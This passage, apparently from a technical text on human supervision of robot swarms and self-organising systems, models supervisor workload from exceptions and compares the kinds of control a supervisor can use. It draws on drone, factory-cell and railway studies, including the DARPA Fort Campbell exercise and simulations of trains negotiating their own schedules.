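Suppose that one person oversees *N* agents. Each agent raises *r* exceptions a minute, each exception takes *s* minutes to handle, and each intervention causes *k* new exceptions on average. (Here *k* does the job that *r* did in the earlier arithmetic on overrides, and *r* is now a rate.) Together the agents raise *N*·*r* original exceptions a minute. By the same arithmetic as before, each one leads to 1/(1 − *k*) interventions in total if *k* is below 1. Multiplying by the time per intervention gives the share of the person's time that exceptions take up:

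load = *N*·*r*·*s* ÷ (1 − *k*)

At a load of 1, the person is busy every second. For example, 20 agents might each raise an exception once every 20 minutes (*r* = 0.05), and their supervisor might need 20 seconds to handle each one (*s* = 1/3).

| *k* | Load with 20 agents | Number of agents at which load reaches 1 | Average wait for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 60 | 10 s |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 30 | 40 s |
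| 0.6 | 0.83 | 24 | 100 s |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 18 | grows without limit |

With *k* = 0 the model gives the same limit as fan-out. Each agent needs 20 seconds of attention in every 20 minutes, so one person could look after 60 agents. At *k* = 0.7 the limit is 18, so the supervisor of 20 agents can no longer keep up, even though the agents raise exceptions of their own no more often than before and the supervisor works just as fast.

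The waits come from the simplest textbook model of a queue, in which exceptions arrive at random and handling times vary widely. The average wait is then *s* × load ÷ (1 − load). If a designer aims for a load just below 1, the supervisor can therefore keep up in theory, but agents will stand idle for minutes.

Each variable gives the designer something to change:

- ***N*** falls if the person deals with groups instead of single agents, or if several people divide the agents between them.
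- ***r*** falls if agents can settle more problems themselves, or if the system has enough spare capacity for small problems to clear. It also falls if agents stop asking permission for routine actions. Goodrich and colleagues cite a survey of existing systems that found a large jump in fan-out where people stepped in only for exceptions instead of approving each action.
- ***s*** falls with prepared commands, software that picks suitable agents, and a display that shows what an agent was trying to do. The scrolling test shows how much a poor display can cost.
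- ***k*** falls if neighbouring agents can absorb a command, if the supervisor can preview its effect on them, or if the supervisor leaves the agents time to settle between commands.

Reducing *k* lowers the load most when *k* is high. Cutting it from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the load by 25%, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0 lowers the load by 10%. The variables also affect one another. Better agents raise fewer exceptions, but the ones that remain are likely to be harder.

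The order in which the supervisor handles exceptions matters too. Sycara and Lewis tested this with simulated search-and-rescue robots that reported when they were in trouble. Operators did worse when they saw requests one at a time, in order of arrival, than when they saw the whole list. Operators whose display put the quickest repair first got robots moving again about as well as those with the full list, and missed fewer victims.

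### What the model leaves out

Like the earlier arithmetic, the model treats *k* as fixed. Suppose instead that *k* rises linearly from 0.2 for an idle supervisor to 0.6 for one who is always busy. With 20 agents, the load settles at 0.59. With 23 it settles at 0.80, with 24 it reaches 1, and with 25 it no longer settles. A supervisor who seems to have plenty of spare time may be only a few agents away from losing control of the work, so a trial with a slightly smaller system could be misleading.

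Handling time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood suggest that it rises with the number of robots, because people spend longer choosing which robot to help and remembering what it was doing. An exception that comes back may also be harder to handle than a new one. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an experiment with 18 volunteers who worked with a swarm through a language model. The volunteers were under more pressure when a sequence of subtasks failed and they had to go back to the model than when the sequence ran without them.

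Exceptions also tend to arrive in bursts, because a broken machine can affect every agent at once. An average taken over a quiet hour is therefore a poor guide to the next five minutes. The model leaves out routine monitoring, conversations with colleagues and the difference between a harmless exception and a dangerous one. People can respond to pressure by giving each robot less attention, and Sycara and Lewis cite studies in which performance per robot declined smoothly with team size instead of collapsing at the fan-out limit.

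An operator's workload may also depend on how many robots they were supervising a moment earlier. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. People tended to report a higher workload when the swarm had just shrunk by two drones than when it had stayed at the same smaller size. The effect disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues report averages and standard errors without significance tests, and their participants watched the drones but didn't control them. If the effect also holds for control, taking a couple of robots away from an overloaded supervisor will initially reduce their workload less than the formula predicts.

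### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can, though the fan-out in a simple maze was only nine. Its evidence comes from field exercises that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran at military training sites built to resemble towns. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset sent drones and ground robots to search buildings, find hostile targets and disable them.

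The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles, which the commander handled the same way as real ones. On 16 November, for example, the commander had 91 real vehicles and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After 30 simulated vehicles joined, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Far fewer were active at once, because the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies put many vehicles out of action.

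Adams and colleagues recorded workload in twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles. A chest strap measured the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and sound. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech workload, and the researchers combined them into an overall score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. An experimenter also asked the commander for ratings about every ten minutes.

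Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours, and none indicated underload. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently by dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) The longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on 17 November, while the communications network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue commands to simulated vehicles. Fan-out would not have predicted this overload, because it had more to do with faulty equipment than with the number of robots.

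The scores are rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual workload value from a model of another task, although vision was probably a large part of the job. The neural networks came from a study of people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The noise meter often failed, and stress seems to have inflated the physical scores. Still, the commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the estimates, so there is no sign that the method missed much overload.

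### What made the scale possible

The team prepared mission plans in advance and tested them in simulation. During a shift, the commander could send one signal to launch a whole phase of several tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. For tactics outside the plan, the commander could name a building and the software would choose nearby vehicles with the right equipment. The vehicles then planned their own routes. In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, an article by Mobility Engineering Technology, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

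Most of these commands took nearly the same effort however many vehicles were involved, and the commanders noticed immediately when they lost them. In some shifts they could not trust the software to choose vehicles, because it would assign real and simulated ones to the same job. One commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the real ones. This commander reported feeling "red lined" when such work was continual, and one of the two described being "stuck in the mud" and unable to attend to anything at a higher level. The person and the swarm were the same, but the effort now grew with the number of vehicles, and planning stopped, much as it does for a super-controller.

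Events on 16 November also give weak evidence of a positive *k*. Important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. When vehicles blocked one another at the start, the commander stepped in sooner than usual instead of letting them sort it out. Later in the visit, further tactics for large groups produced more blockages. Overload reached 16% of the estimates during the visit and fell to about 5% afterwards. But the commander was also under stress and launching more vehicles, which would have caused blockages anyway.

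Designers of other systems can draw only limited conclusions from these exercises. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a new operator would probably need longer for each intervention. The commander also had a crew, which included safety spotters, people who changed batteries, and a team member who often decided which tactics to issue. The swarm was not fully self-organising, because a central program passed on commands and assigned many of the vehicles.

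Later work on delivery drones also suggests that the number of vehicles is a poor guide by itself. Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, modelled a pilot supervising a large fleet of autonomous drones over a city. Adding aircraft had a small effect on workload, and other visual and mental demands seemed to matter more. Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research* reports a study in a delivery company's simulator in which the number of aircraft had little effect on the supervisor's performance. Yet the same university's *Drones for disaster response* describes it as a success that pilots could supervise four aircraft in complex situations. One person may be able to handle four aircraft in one setting and a hundred in another, because a delivery drone on a routine flight may hardly ever raise an exception,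 while an aircraft at a wildfire may raise many that take a long time to resolve.

### Adding a second person

If one person cannot keep up, the obvious remedy is to add another. *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators* (Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß, 2023) studied how two people can share a swarm. Its 52 participants, all staff and students, worked in 26 random pairs. Each person drove a simulated leader robot and saw only that robot's view, while 20 worker robots followed the two leaders or formed a chain that kept the teams connected. Each pair earned points by bringing enough workers to each task, and some tasks needed twelve workers.

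Every pair did one ten-minute trial in which they could send workers to each other and one in which they could not. Without sharing, both teams had to travel to any task that was too big for one of them. Fourteen pairs could talk, while the other twelve could only request robots through the interface.

| Comparison | Averages | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Score, sharing against no sharing | 96.6 and 103.0 | 0.112 |
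| Distance travelled, sharing against no sharing | 10.4 m and 11.1 m | 0.044 |
| Workload (1 to 7), sharing against no sharing | 3.59 and 3.31 | 0.056 |
| Score, talking against messages only | 103.4 and 95.7 | 0.030 |

Sharing reduced the robots' travel but did not raise the score, and if anything it increased the workload. Miyauchi and colleagues suggest that people who could share moved further apart, which left more workers in the connecting chain and fewer available for tasks. Some then waited for reinforcements. Most participants still thought sharing was useful, including many who scored lower with it. Talking helped, which suggests that coordination takes effort, and that it takes more effort over a poor channel. No one worked alone in this experiment, so it cannot show whether two people do better than one. Habib and colleagues compared one person with two in their factory-cell experiment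 and found no significant gain in output.

The commanders at Fort Campbell tried working together in their last shift, one taking the west of the site and the other the east. The one who wore the sensors had no overload and said the workload was lower. The other felt it was higher. That commander had to warn the first about possible conflicts and found it hard to tell whose actions had caused an event near the boundary.

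In the model, events of this kind raise *k*, because one person's interventions create exceptions for the other. Twenty agents at *k* = 0.7 gave one supervisor a load of 1.11. Two supervisors would have a load of 0.56 each if nothing else changed. If an unclear boundary raised *k* to 0.85, the total load would double to 2.22, and each supervisor would again have 1.11. A designer should therefore divide the agents where they interact least, even if that gives the supervisors unequal numbers of agents.

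People can also divide the work by type of command. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* proposes a commander who gives single orders to the whole team, operators who direct individual robots, and coordinators for robots that depend on one another. These roles match the three classes of control effort, so detailed work need not take time away from planning. Operators can each have their own robots, or share them as in a call centre, where whoever is free takes the next request.

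Sharing one queue between supervisors, as in a call centre, can shorten waits but makes people deal with agents they have not been following. Suppose two supervisors have 20 agents each at *k* = 0.5. An exception waits 40 seconds on average if they keep separate groups, and 16 seconds if they share a queue. But if dealing with unfamiliar agents adds five seconds to each intervention, the average wait in the shared queue rises to 57 seconds. Spare time helps under either arrangement, and simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggest that operators who share robots may be more effective when they work below full capacity.

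## Choosing what the human can change

Supervisors can only make the changes the interface offers. If the only control is a button that sends one shuttle to one robot, the supervisor will respond to every problem by moving a shuttle, even when the cause is a power shortage or a bad production plan. The designer's choice of controls therefore affects how many overrides a supervisor makes and how much each one disturbs the other agents.

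The table lists six kinds of change. Those at the top leave the agents the most to decide.

| What the human changes | Example | What an agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change the rules | Only the safety manager may allow trains to skip stops | Everything within the rules, and sometimes the rules themselves |
| Goals and limits | Finish fifteen products without exceeding the energy limit | How to reach the goal |
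| Parameters and incentives | Make a power-hungry robot less attractive | Whether the change outweighs other considerations |
| Signals in the environment | Put a virtual marker on a map to attract searching robots | Whether to respond, and how |
| Commands to a group | Tell ten robots to gather at one point | Its own path |
| One agent's decision (override) | Send shuttle D to robot W6 | Very little |

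An override replaces most of an agent's decision but may directly affect only that agent. A change near the top of the table leaves each agent free to choose but can mislead all of them at once. A designer therefore has to consider both how much of an agent's decision a change replaces and how many agents it affects.

### Rules about rules

Rigos and colleagues take their idea of nested rules from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. They argue that railway track is a resource of this kind, because a slot that one train uses is lost to the others and because EU law gives outside companies access to the track. Ostrom's scheme has three levels:

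- Operational rules govern everyday interactions, such as which of two trains goes first.
- Collective-choice rules govern how the participants can change the operational rules.
- Constitutional rules govern who may make such changes.

In the railway proposal, the participants are trains, which could suggest temporary priority rules at a congested junction, such as giving way to the train with the highest cost of passenger delay per minute. They would negotiate or vote, then keep or revise the rule depending on the results. Human traffic controllers would have no vote but would make sure the trains' decisions respect safety and operational constraints.

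Suppose regional trains keep having to give way to mainline trains at the junction. Rigos and colleagues point out that prioritising mainline trains may be efficient but can leave people in the regions with worse access to transport. A controller could override the system each time by holding back the mainline train. The railway could instead adopt a collective-choice rule against any priority that makes a train wait more than ten minutes, or a constitutional rule that gives regional trains more votes. Either rule could make dozens of overrides unnecessary, but it would take longer to agree on and its effects would be harder to foresee.

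Nobody has tested the proposal. Rigos and colleagues know of no self-organising system whose agents deliberately rewrite their own rules to reach a goal, and they recommend simulations before any pilot project. It is unclear whether trains could agree on a sensible rule in the few minutes before a delay spreads. The actions they want to make available to trains also include skipping stops and cancelling services. Higher-level rules would determine which actions a train may use, so whoever writes those rules has a great deal of influence without giving any train an order.

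### Goals, limits and policies

In *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems*, the "Man On The Loop" guides agents through policies that apply to all of them. The model includes psychological, social and cultural influences on the agents' behaviour. *MOTL Control Paradigm*, a summary by one of the researchers, describes simulations in which the supervisor did not intervene, gave direct commands or changed policies. It says that changing policies improved coordination and reduced the supervisor's workload, but gives no figures. The researchers validated the model by comparing their simulation with natural systems, which is weak evidence about the workload of real supervisors.

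Hexmoor's *Oversight of Reorganization in Massive Multiagent Systems* shows more clearly how such a policy works, using simulated football. Before the match, the user chooses a norm for each team (attack, defend or self-gain). A norm is a set of rules that all the players share about when to change roles. The players choose their own roles by comparing what each role requires with their speed, ball control and kick. A user who wants a more defensive team selects a different norm and leaves the players to work out who should drop back.

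A policy is one of five forms of delegation in Miller's *Delegation Architectures*. A supervisor can also set a goal, lay down a plan, list things to avoid, or list things to achieve along the way. Agents given a goal may use any available means, whereas agents given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome. Both must report if they cannot do what the supervisor asked.

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when something breaks. If the supervisor's goal is to finish a rush order by noon, the shuttles can go around a broken robot. If the supervisor has planned which robot to use for each step, the shuttles have to stop and report, and the supervisor has another exception to handle.

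Reporting is harder in a self-organising system than in Miller's prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The prototype's planning program works with the whole mission plan, so it can warn the user if a target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. In a factory cell, every shuttle may be making good progress while the cell as a whole is going to miss its goal. The designer needs to add a measure of the group's progress, or the supervisor will set a goal and get no warning before the deadline passes.

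Limits raise a similar problem. The shuttles have no rule about total energy use, so someone has to translate an energy limit into a quantity that affects their choices.

### Parameters and incentives

*Cooperation models between humans and artificial self-organizing systems* proposes implicit cooperation, which is one way to do this. The human changes a number in the agents' decision rule (a parameter) or what the agents gain from a choice (an incentive), and the agents weigh the change along with everything else they know. For example, a supervisor could make the shuttles give more weight to distance, or award them points for using an economical robot. An incentive can backfire if it rewards the wrong thing; for instance, shuttles that earn points for saving energy could score highly by standing still.

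An invented example shows how a parameter differs from an override. Suppose a robot's pull on a shuttle equals the robot's strength minus the distance between them, and each shuttle goes to the robot with the stronger pull. Robot A has a strength of 10 and robot B has a strength of 8. Robot A uses a lot of power, so the supervisor lowers its strength to 8.

| | Distance to A | Distance to B | Choice with A at 10 | Choice with A at 8 |
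|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle 1 | 4 | 3 | A (6 against 5) | B (4 against 5) |
| Shuttle 2 | 1 | 6 | A (9 against 2) | A (7 against 2) |

Both shuttles choose A at first, and the change moves only shuttle 1. Any strength between 3 and 9 would have had the same effect, so the supervisor does not need an exact value. The sliders in the Valenciennes factory cell influence shuttles in much the same way.

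The supervisor could also have sent shuttle 1 to B directly, but would then have had to work out which shuttle to move. Moving shuttle 1 slightly shortens its trip, but moving shuttle 2 would lengthen its trip from 1 to 6. When the supervisor changes the parameter instead, the right shuttle moves because each one takes its own distance into account. Shuttle 1 can also still respond to events. If a queue at B reduces B's strength to 6, B's pull on shuttle 1 falls to 3. The shuttle then turns back to A, where the pull is 4, whereas after an override it would have joined the queue.

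One advantage of the override is that it ends when shuttle 1 reaches B. Robot A's strength stays at 8 until someone raises it, so later shuttles will keep avoiding A even if the power shortage is over.

A badly set parameter can misdirect many agents at once. If the supervisor lowers A's strength to 2, both shuttles go to B, robot A stands idle, and shuttle 2 travels six times as far as it needs to. Fifty shuttles in shuttle 2's position would all make the same unnecessary trip, whereas overriding the wrong shuttle would send only that one to B.

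Even a small adjustment can make many agents switch at once if they are in similar positions. If twenty shuttles are all where shuttle 1 is, they all choose A when its strength is 9.1 and B when it is 8.9. In a real cell, the growing queue at B would weaken B's signal and turn some of them away, but only if the signal changes before they have all committed.

Changing a parameter can also have the opposite effect to the one an operator expects. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) gives the example of two drones that start 100 metres apart and try to keep a distance of 50 metres. If they accelerate and brake at 10 metres per second squared, they overshoot and then swing between 40 and 60 metres apart. An operator might try to reduce the swing by halving the acceleration, but the drones then take longer to stop, so they swing between 30 and 70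 metres apart.

Saffre and colleagues also simulated 37 drones in formation, running the simulation a thousand times for each of three accelerations. Reducing the acceleration from 15 to 10 made little difference to the formation, but reducing it from 10 to 5 blurred its outer rings into a cloud. An operator who had tried only the first reduction would have no warning of the second's effect. Saffre and colleagues therefore want interfaces to let operators preview a change, and designers to look for unsafe combinations of speed and acceleration in advance.

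Despite these risks, changing parameters lets a supervisor do things that setting a destination does not. According to *Fluidic Body*, most methods for operating a swarm specify a place to reach or a shape to hold. That is not enough if the robots have to flow around one object and push another, because the two tasks require different behaviour in the same place.

### Signals in the environment

Signals suit cases where the human knows something about a particular place. In the patrol system that Saffre and colleagues simulated, drones share a digital map on which a virtual signal builds up wherever no drone has been recently. Drones head for strong signals and remove them by visiting. The operator can paint new areas onto the map, erase others, or drop a large amount of signal at one spot as a "honeypot" to attract drones. The drones' visits wear the honeypot away, so the operator does not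 have to remember to remove it.

In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) designed signals for a swarm modelled on honeybees looking for a new nest. Robots leave a hub to explore, then return and advertise the sites they have found. They advertise good sites for longer, which draws more robots to those sites. The swarm commits to a site once enough robots have gathered there.

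Crandall and colleagues first simulated 100 robots in ten environments with no human involved. In the easiest, 99.5% of the robots committed to the best site. In two others, fewer than 10% did, and about 70% settled for an adequate site near the hub because the best site was far away among traps and obstacles. A person who knew about the best site could have helped.

One proposal is for the robots to treat what the operator knows as one more piece of information, because an operator with full authority becomes a single point of failure. Suppose the robots' hub has to move out of an area that will soon be dangerous, and the robots cannot sense the threat. The operator places a beacon to attract them towards safety. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and may settle for a poor site. If it is too weak, they may choose an otherwise excellent site inside the danger area.

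The design therefore limits the operator's influence. A "bug bait" attracts robots and a "bug bomb" repels them, but each robot has some chance of ignoring either. Both expire after a while, and the operator has to wait before placing another. These limits reduce the damage that a distracted or mistaken operator can do, but they also hold back an operator who is right and in a hurry. Crandall and colleagues expect a swarm to lose fault tolerance as the operator gains influence, though they hope it will lose only a little when that influence is moderate. They proposed this trade-off as a hypothesis and left user studies for later.

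They also warn about mission-level commands, such as changing how much safety counts when robots rate a site. These need much less micromanagement than baits but are riskier, because the robots have no model of strategy with which to correct a poor choice. After a poor command, the robots still make many decisions themselves, but they base all of them on the wrong priorities.

Another approach is to control one robot that the others respond to. Crandall and colleagues left this out of their design because their operator would know too little about the movements of individual robots. It may work well where the operator can see the robots. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* found no significant sign that the advantage of its shepherding interface over teleoperation depended on how strongly the agents stuck together.

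### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Indirect influence may not always be better. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared direct selection of robots with shaping the environment and leaving the robots to react, in a simulated search for information. Objects worth between 1 and 50 points appeared at random places and lost value while no robot was close enough to collect from them. The 32 participants, most of them students, trained for 25 minutes and then did seven five-minute missions on five maps.

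Some participants drew a rectangle around a group of robots and gave the group a command, such as stop, come here or spread out. The others placed beacons on the map. Any robot that came within a beacon's range adopted the beacon's command, and the beacon stayed active until the operator removed it. These are the averages for missions with 100 robots:

| Measure | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
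| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Commands per mission | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each command | 10 | 30 |
| Times a robot changed behaviour, per mission | 428 | 1,027 |

Selection did better, and all four differences were significant. People with beacons gave fewer commands but changed the robots' behaviour more than twice as often. They tended to score lower when each command affected more robots (a correlation of −0.45). With selection, people who gave more commands tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.41). That result was only marginally significant, and good operators may simply be more active.

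Beacons tended to fall further behind selection as swarms grew, even though one beacon can direct any number of robots. Kolling and colleagues fitted a line to the scores for swarms of 50 to 200 robots. On the fitted values, the two methods are almost equal with 50 robots, at about 690 points, but with 200 robots selection drops to about 570 and beacons to about 470. An overall test found no significant interaction between method and swarm size, so the widening gap is only suggestive.

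Kolling and colleagues also ran the missions without an operator. The next table shows the average share of the available information that 100 robots collected. In the random motion column, the robots kept their starting behaviour, so these figures show what an operator would have achieved by doing nothing.

| Map | Selection | Beacons | Random motion | Random motion, plus seeking visible objects | Potential fields |
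|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 53% |
| Rooms and corridors | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| Both kinds of obstacle, unknown to the operator | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 56% |

In open space, the operators would have done better on average to leave the robots alone. Random motion quickly spread the robots over the whole map, and the operators probably spoiled this by gathering them around the objects they could see.

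Obstacles affected human operators less than they affected robots that moved at random and sought visible objects. Between the open map and the one with rooms and corridors, those robots fell from 68% to 30%, while people using selection fell from 49% to 35%. Kolling and colleagues conclude that humans adapt better to complex environments. But people also started from a lower result, and on the last three maps they did not differ significantly from the two random swarms. The swarm with potential fields, in which robots repelled one another and moved towards objects, beat the human operators on every map.

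The comparison with potential fields is somewhat unfair to the operators, because Kolling and colleagues wrote that algorithm for this particular task but gave the operators only general-purpose commands and no automatic seeking. They did this deliberately, because designers cannot anticipate everything a real mission will require. Practice also helps. In the open map, experienced operators who had worked on the system collected 72% of the information with selection, which is close to the best autonomous results, and 55% with beacons.

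These results count against always preferring indirect influence, but less than they first appear to. The robots had to obey the beacons, whereas a robot can ignore the baits used by Crandall and colleagues. Such a beacon replaces as much of the robots' decision as a command to a group does, and it also affects any robot that happens to pass, whether or not the operator intended it to. Kolling and colleagues consider parameter changes the most indirect influence on a swarm, but they did not test them. The experiment does not support overriding single robots either, since the average command under selection went to ten robots.

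A compulsory command should reach only the agents that need it and end when they no longer need it. Before deciding which controls to add, the designer should also measure how well the agents do without human input, and repeat the measurement in conditions the agents were not designed for.

### Short and long time scales

Saffre and colleagues argue that direct control suits short periods, up to about the life of a drone's battery, and that indirect control suits longer ones. In their direct method, the operator flies one leader drone while the others arrange themselves around it, and can adjust the spacing, speed and acceleration of the whole group. A patrol that lasts for days or weeks is different, because no one can fly a leader for that long and the drones have to take turns recharging. For this, the operator paints the area and lets the drones plan their own flights. (Saffre and colleagues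 call the short time scale tactical and the long one operational, which is the reverse of how this text uses the words.)

Their simulations had no human operators, so they do not show that people work better this way. But the argument still makes sense, because the longer a change lasts, the more unforeseen events will occur, and agents can adapt to them only if the change leaves them some freedom. An order to fly to a particular point may be good for two minutes and absurd after two hours, while an instruction to keep an area under observation may be good for a month.

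Indirect changes can also be too slow. A drone that is recharging will not respond to a honeypot until its next flight. If a person walks into the path of a group of robots, the supervisor needs a command that takes effect immediately. Direct control may also help keep the operator aware of what the swarm is doing. Saffre and colleagues consider it an open question how to maintain that awareness under indirect control and how to manage the switch between direct and indirect control.

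### The case for central control

Some researchers think that swarms should not be left to make decisions on dangerous missions. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (2026) compares ways of controlling unmanned vehicles in defence, search and rescue, and infrastructure monitoring. It finds central control better in efficiency, fault tolerance, predictability, adaptability and the integration of human command, but only if the swarm has backup command nodes and a mesh network, in which messages can take many routes. According to the paper, decentralised control is incompatible with high-consequence operations because it limits human oversight and cannot optimise the operation as a whole.

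Much of this is persuasive. A commander who must answer for an attack or an evacuation needs to know beforehand what the vehicles will do, and emergent behaviour is hard to predict. Agents that react to their surroundings can also waste scarce resources. If only one drone carries medical supplies, a planner with information on every casualty can send it where it is most useful, while the drone acting on its own might go to the nearest casualty.

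The conclusion rests on a comparative analysis, though, and the paper defines a swarm very broadly, as any three or more vehicles that work towards a shared objective under unified command. A person can follow three vehicles closely, so a method that works for three may not work for two hundred. Backup nodes help when equipment fails, but they don't protect against a commander who misunderstands the situation, because each node would pass on the same mistaken order. Baits that robots can ignore are meant to limit this kind of error.

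Central control also need not make the human a super-controller, because a central program can make most of the decisions while the human monitors it. The 2026 paper calls for such a system to explain its decisions and report its confidence in them, so that the human can judge when to intervene.

A designer can accept the argument about dangerous actions without centralising everything. Often only a few actions need central authority, such as firing a weapon or entering a building with people inside. A human can approve each of these, with a deputy to take over if the human is unavailable, while the vehicles keep choosing their own routes and spacing. The human should also be able to stop the whole system. If most of the agents' actions would need approval, the designer is better off building a central system from the start.

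### Matching the change to the situation

The table below is a starting point for a system like the factory cell or a patrol swarm. The expiry times are judgements that a designer would have to test in simulation. A supervisor who wants a change to last longer has to check whether the reason for it still exists and renew it. Some protective limits should not run on a timer, because letting them lapse while the hazard remains would be dangerous.

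| Situation | Permitted change | Limit | Expiry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents are coping, and the human knows nothing that they do not | None | The supervisor may try changes in a simulation | None needed |
| The agents repeatedly make the same unfair trade-off | A new rule or goal | A named person approves it after a simulation; safety rules stay fixed | Review after three months |
| A shortage affects the whole system | A parameter or incentive | Only values that the designer has tested, with a preview | When the shortage or the shift ends, whichever comes first |
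| The human knows that a place is important, but the agents cannot sense this | A signal at that place | Agents may ignore it; the supervisor must wait before placing another | Ten minutes |
| Part of the swarm is stuck | A command to that group | Only the agents that are stuck | When they are free, or after two minutes |
| A rush order or a known fault concerns one agent | An override | One decision by that agent | When the agent has carried it out |
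| People are working in an area | A limit that keeps agents out | Only an authorised person can remove it | No timer; ends when that person confirms that the area is clear |
| An agent is about to do something that nobody can undo | Human approval or refusal | Only actions on a list drawn up in advance; a deputy can decide | After that one action |

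## Deciding when the human steps in and when control goes back

Many exceptions never need to reach a person. Agents can settle some of them by negotiating, and a default can cover the cases where they fail to agree. Naldini and colleagues designed their railway scheme this way to handle perturbations, the small delays that put trains behind their timetable. The scheme does not cover major disruptions, because those require timetable changes that several organisations have to agree on.

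### How trains settle a conflict

Every five minutes, the trains receive a report of the traffic and the current traffic plan, which sets each train's route and the order in which trains pass. A round of negotiation then has five steps:

1. Each train finds its neighbours. It works out which sections of track it could occupy in the next 15 minutes, on any route open to it. Any train that could occupy one of the same sections in that time is a neighbour.
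2. Each train proposes options. It looks for routes and schedules that keep the cost of delay low for itself and its neighbours, and treats the paths of all other trains as fixed. In the tests, each train kept at most two options of its own, the best it had found and the current plan. It then added its neighbours' options to the list.
3. The trains check which options fit together. Two options clash if they put two trains on the same section at the same time.
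4. The trains seek consensus. Each starts with its cheapest option and looks at what its neighbours have selected. If there is a clash, it switches to the option that fits with the most neighbours, and takes the cheapest if several are equally good.
5. The control centre merges the results. Trains that reached consensus get their new paths, and a group that failed to agree keeps the current plan. Software then looks for clashes between trains that were too far apart to negotiate, and repairs them without changing what the trains agreed for the next 15 minutes.

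Trains do not reveal what a delay costs them, because competing companies want to keep this private. So if two trains both plan to go first at a junction, the one that happens to reconsider first gives way, even if its delay costs more. Such disputes are less common than one might expect, because each train has already allowed for a guess at its neighbours' costs.

*Trains of the Future*, an article by the project's funder, JPI Urban Europe, says the fallback is the original schedule. In the design by Naldini and colleagues, the fallback is the latest traffic plan, which earlier rounds may have changed. The latest plan is probably the safer default, because late trains may no longer be able to keep to the original schedule.

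### How the trains compared with central management

Naldini and colleagues simulated a busy 60-kilometre line between Segrate and Ospitaletto in northern Italy, which carries freight, regional, intercity and high-speed trains. They ran 35 scenarios with 93 trains each, using distributions based on historical records to set how late trains entered the line. The table shows how much less delay the negotiating trains had, on average, than trains under other methods.

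| Compared with | Reduction in total delay | Reduction in delay weighted by its cost |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 28% | 31% |
| Central program | 4% | 5% |
| Central program with a shortlist of routes | 2% | 3% |

The central programs had three minutes for each decision. When Naldini and colleagues gave the first program an hour, it did slightly better than the trains on total delay but not significantly differently on weighted delay. An hour is too long for a railway that needs a new plan every five minutes. The trains' five steps took 49 seconds on average, and would take just over four minutes if each step took its longest recorded time.

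The trains did well mainly because each had a smaller problem to solve. A train typically had about ten neighbours, while the central program had to plan for up to 40 trains at once and often ran out of time. Computing power may also have helped, because each train had its own three minutes to look for options and the central program had three minutes for the whole line.

The trains reached consensus in all 1,974 negotiations, and in 82% of them no train had to change its first choice. The software had to repair clashes in only 3.5% of cases. The unbroken consensus is encouraging, but it means the experiment never tested the fallback.

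The test conditions were also unusual. The real timetable left so little room for improvement that Naldini and colleagues squeezed a full day's traffic into seven hours. All the delays began with trains entering the line late, so the tests included no failed signals or blocked tracks. The study compared the trains with programs and a simple rule, not with human dispatchers, so the 4% does not measure an improvement on how the line runs today.

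The project also simulated a 37-kilometre rural line between Guingamp and Paimpol in France, and Copenhagen's suburban network. The Copenhagen network has 170 kilometres of track and carries more than 16,000 passengers in the three-hour morning peak. According to a JPI Urban Europe article, self-organisation performed about as well as central management on all three, but the article gives no figures for delays. The researchers ran out of time to explore the Copenhagen case fully. They predicted passenger numbers there 20 minutes ahead, and had trouble with important events that fell just outside that window.

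No dispatcher took part in the Italian simulations, and software did the control centre's work. Paola Pellegrini, the project's coordinator, expects hybrid systems in which trains make some decisions, perhaps starting on rural lines within five to ten years. It is still unclear which decisions dispatchers would keep.

Disruptions are an obvious candidate for human intervention, and so are groups of trains that repeatedly fail to agree. A dispatcher might not notice such a group, because its trains carry on with the old plan. After three failures in a row, that plan is at least 15 minutes out of date, so the system should count failures and alert the dispatcher.

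### The dilemma of management by exception

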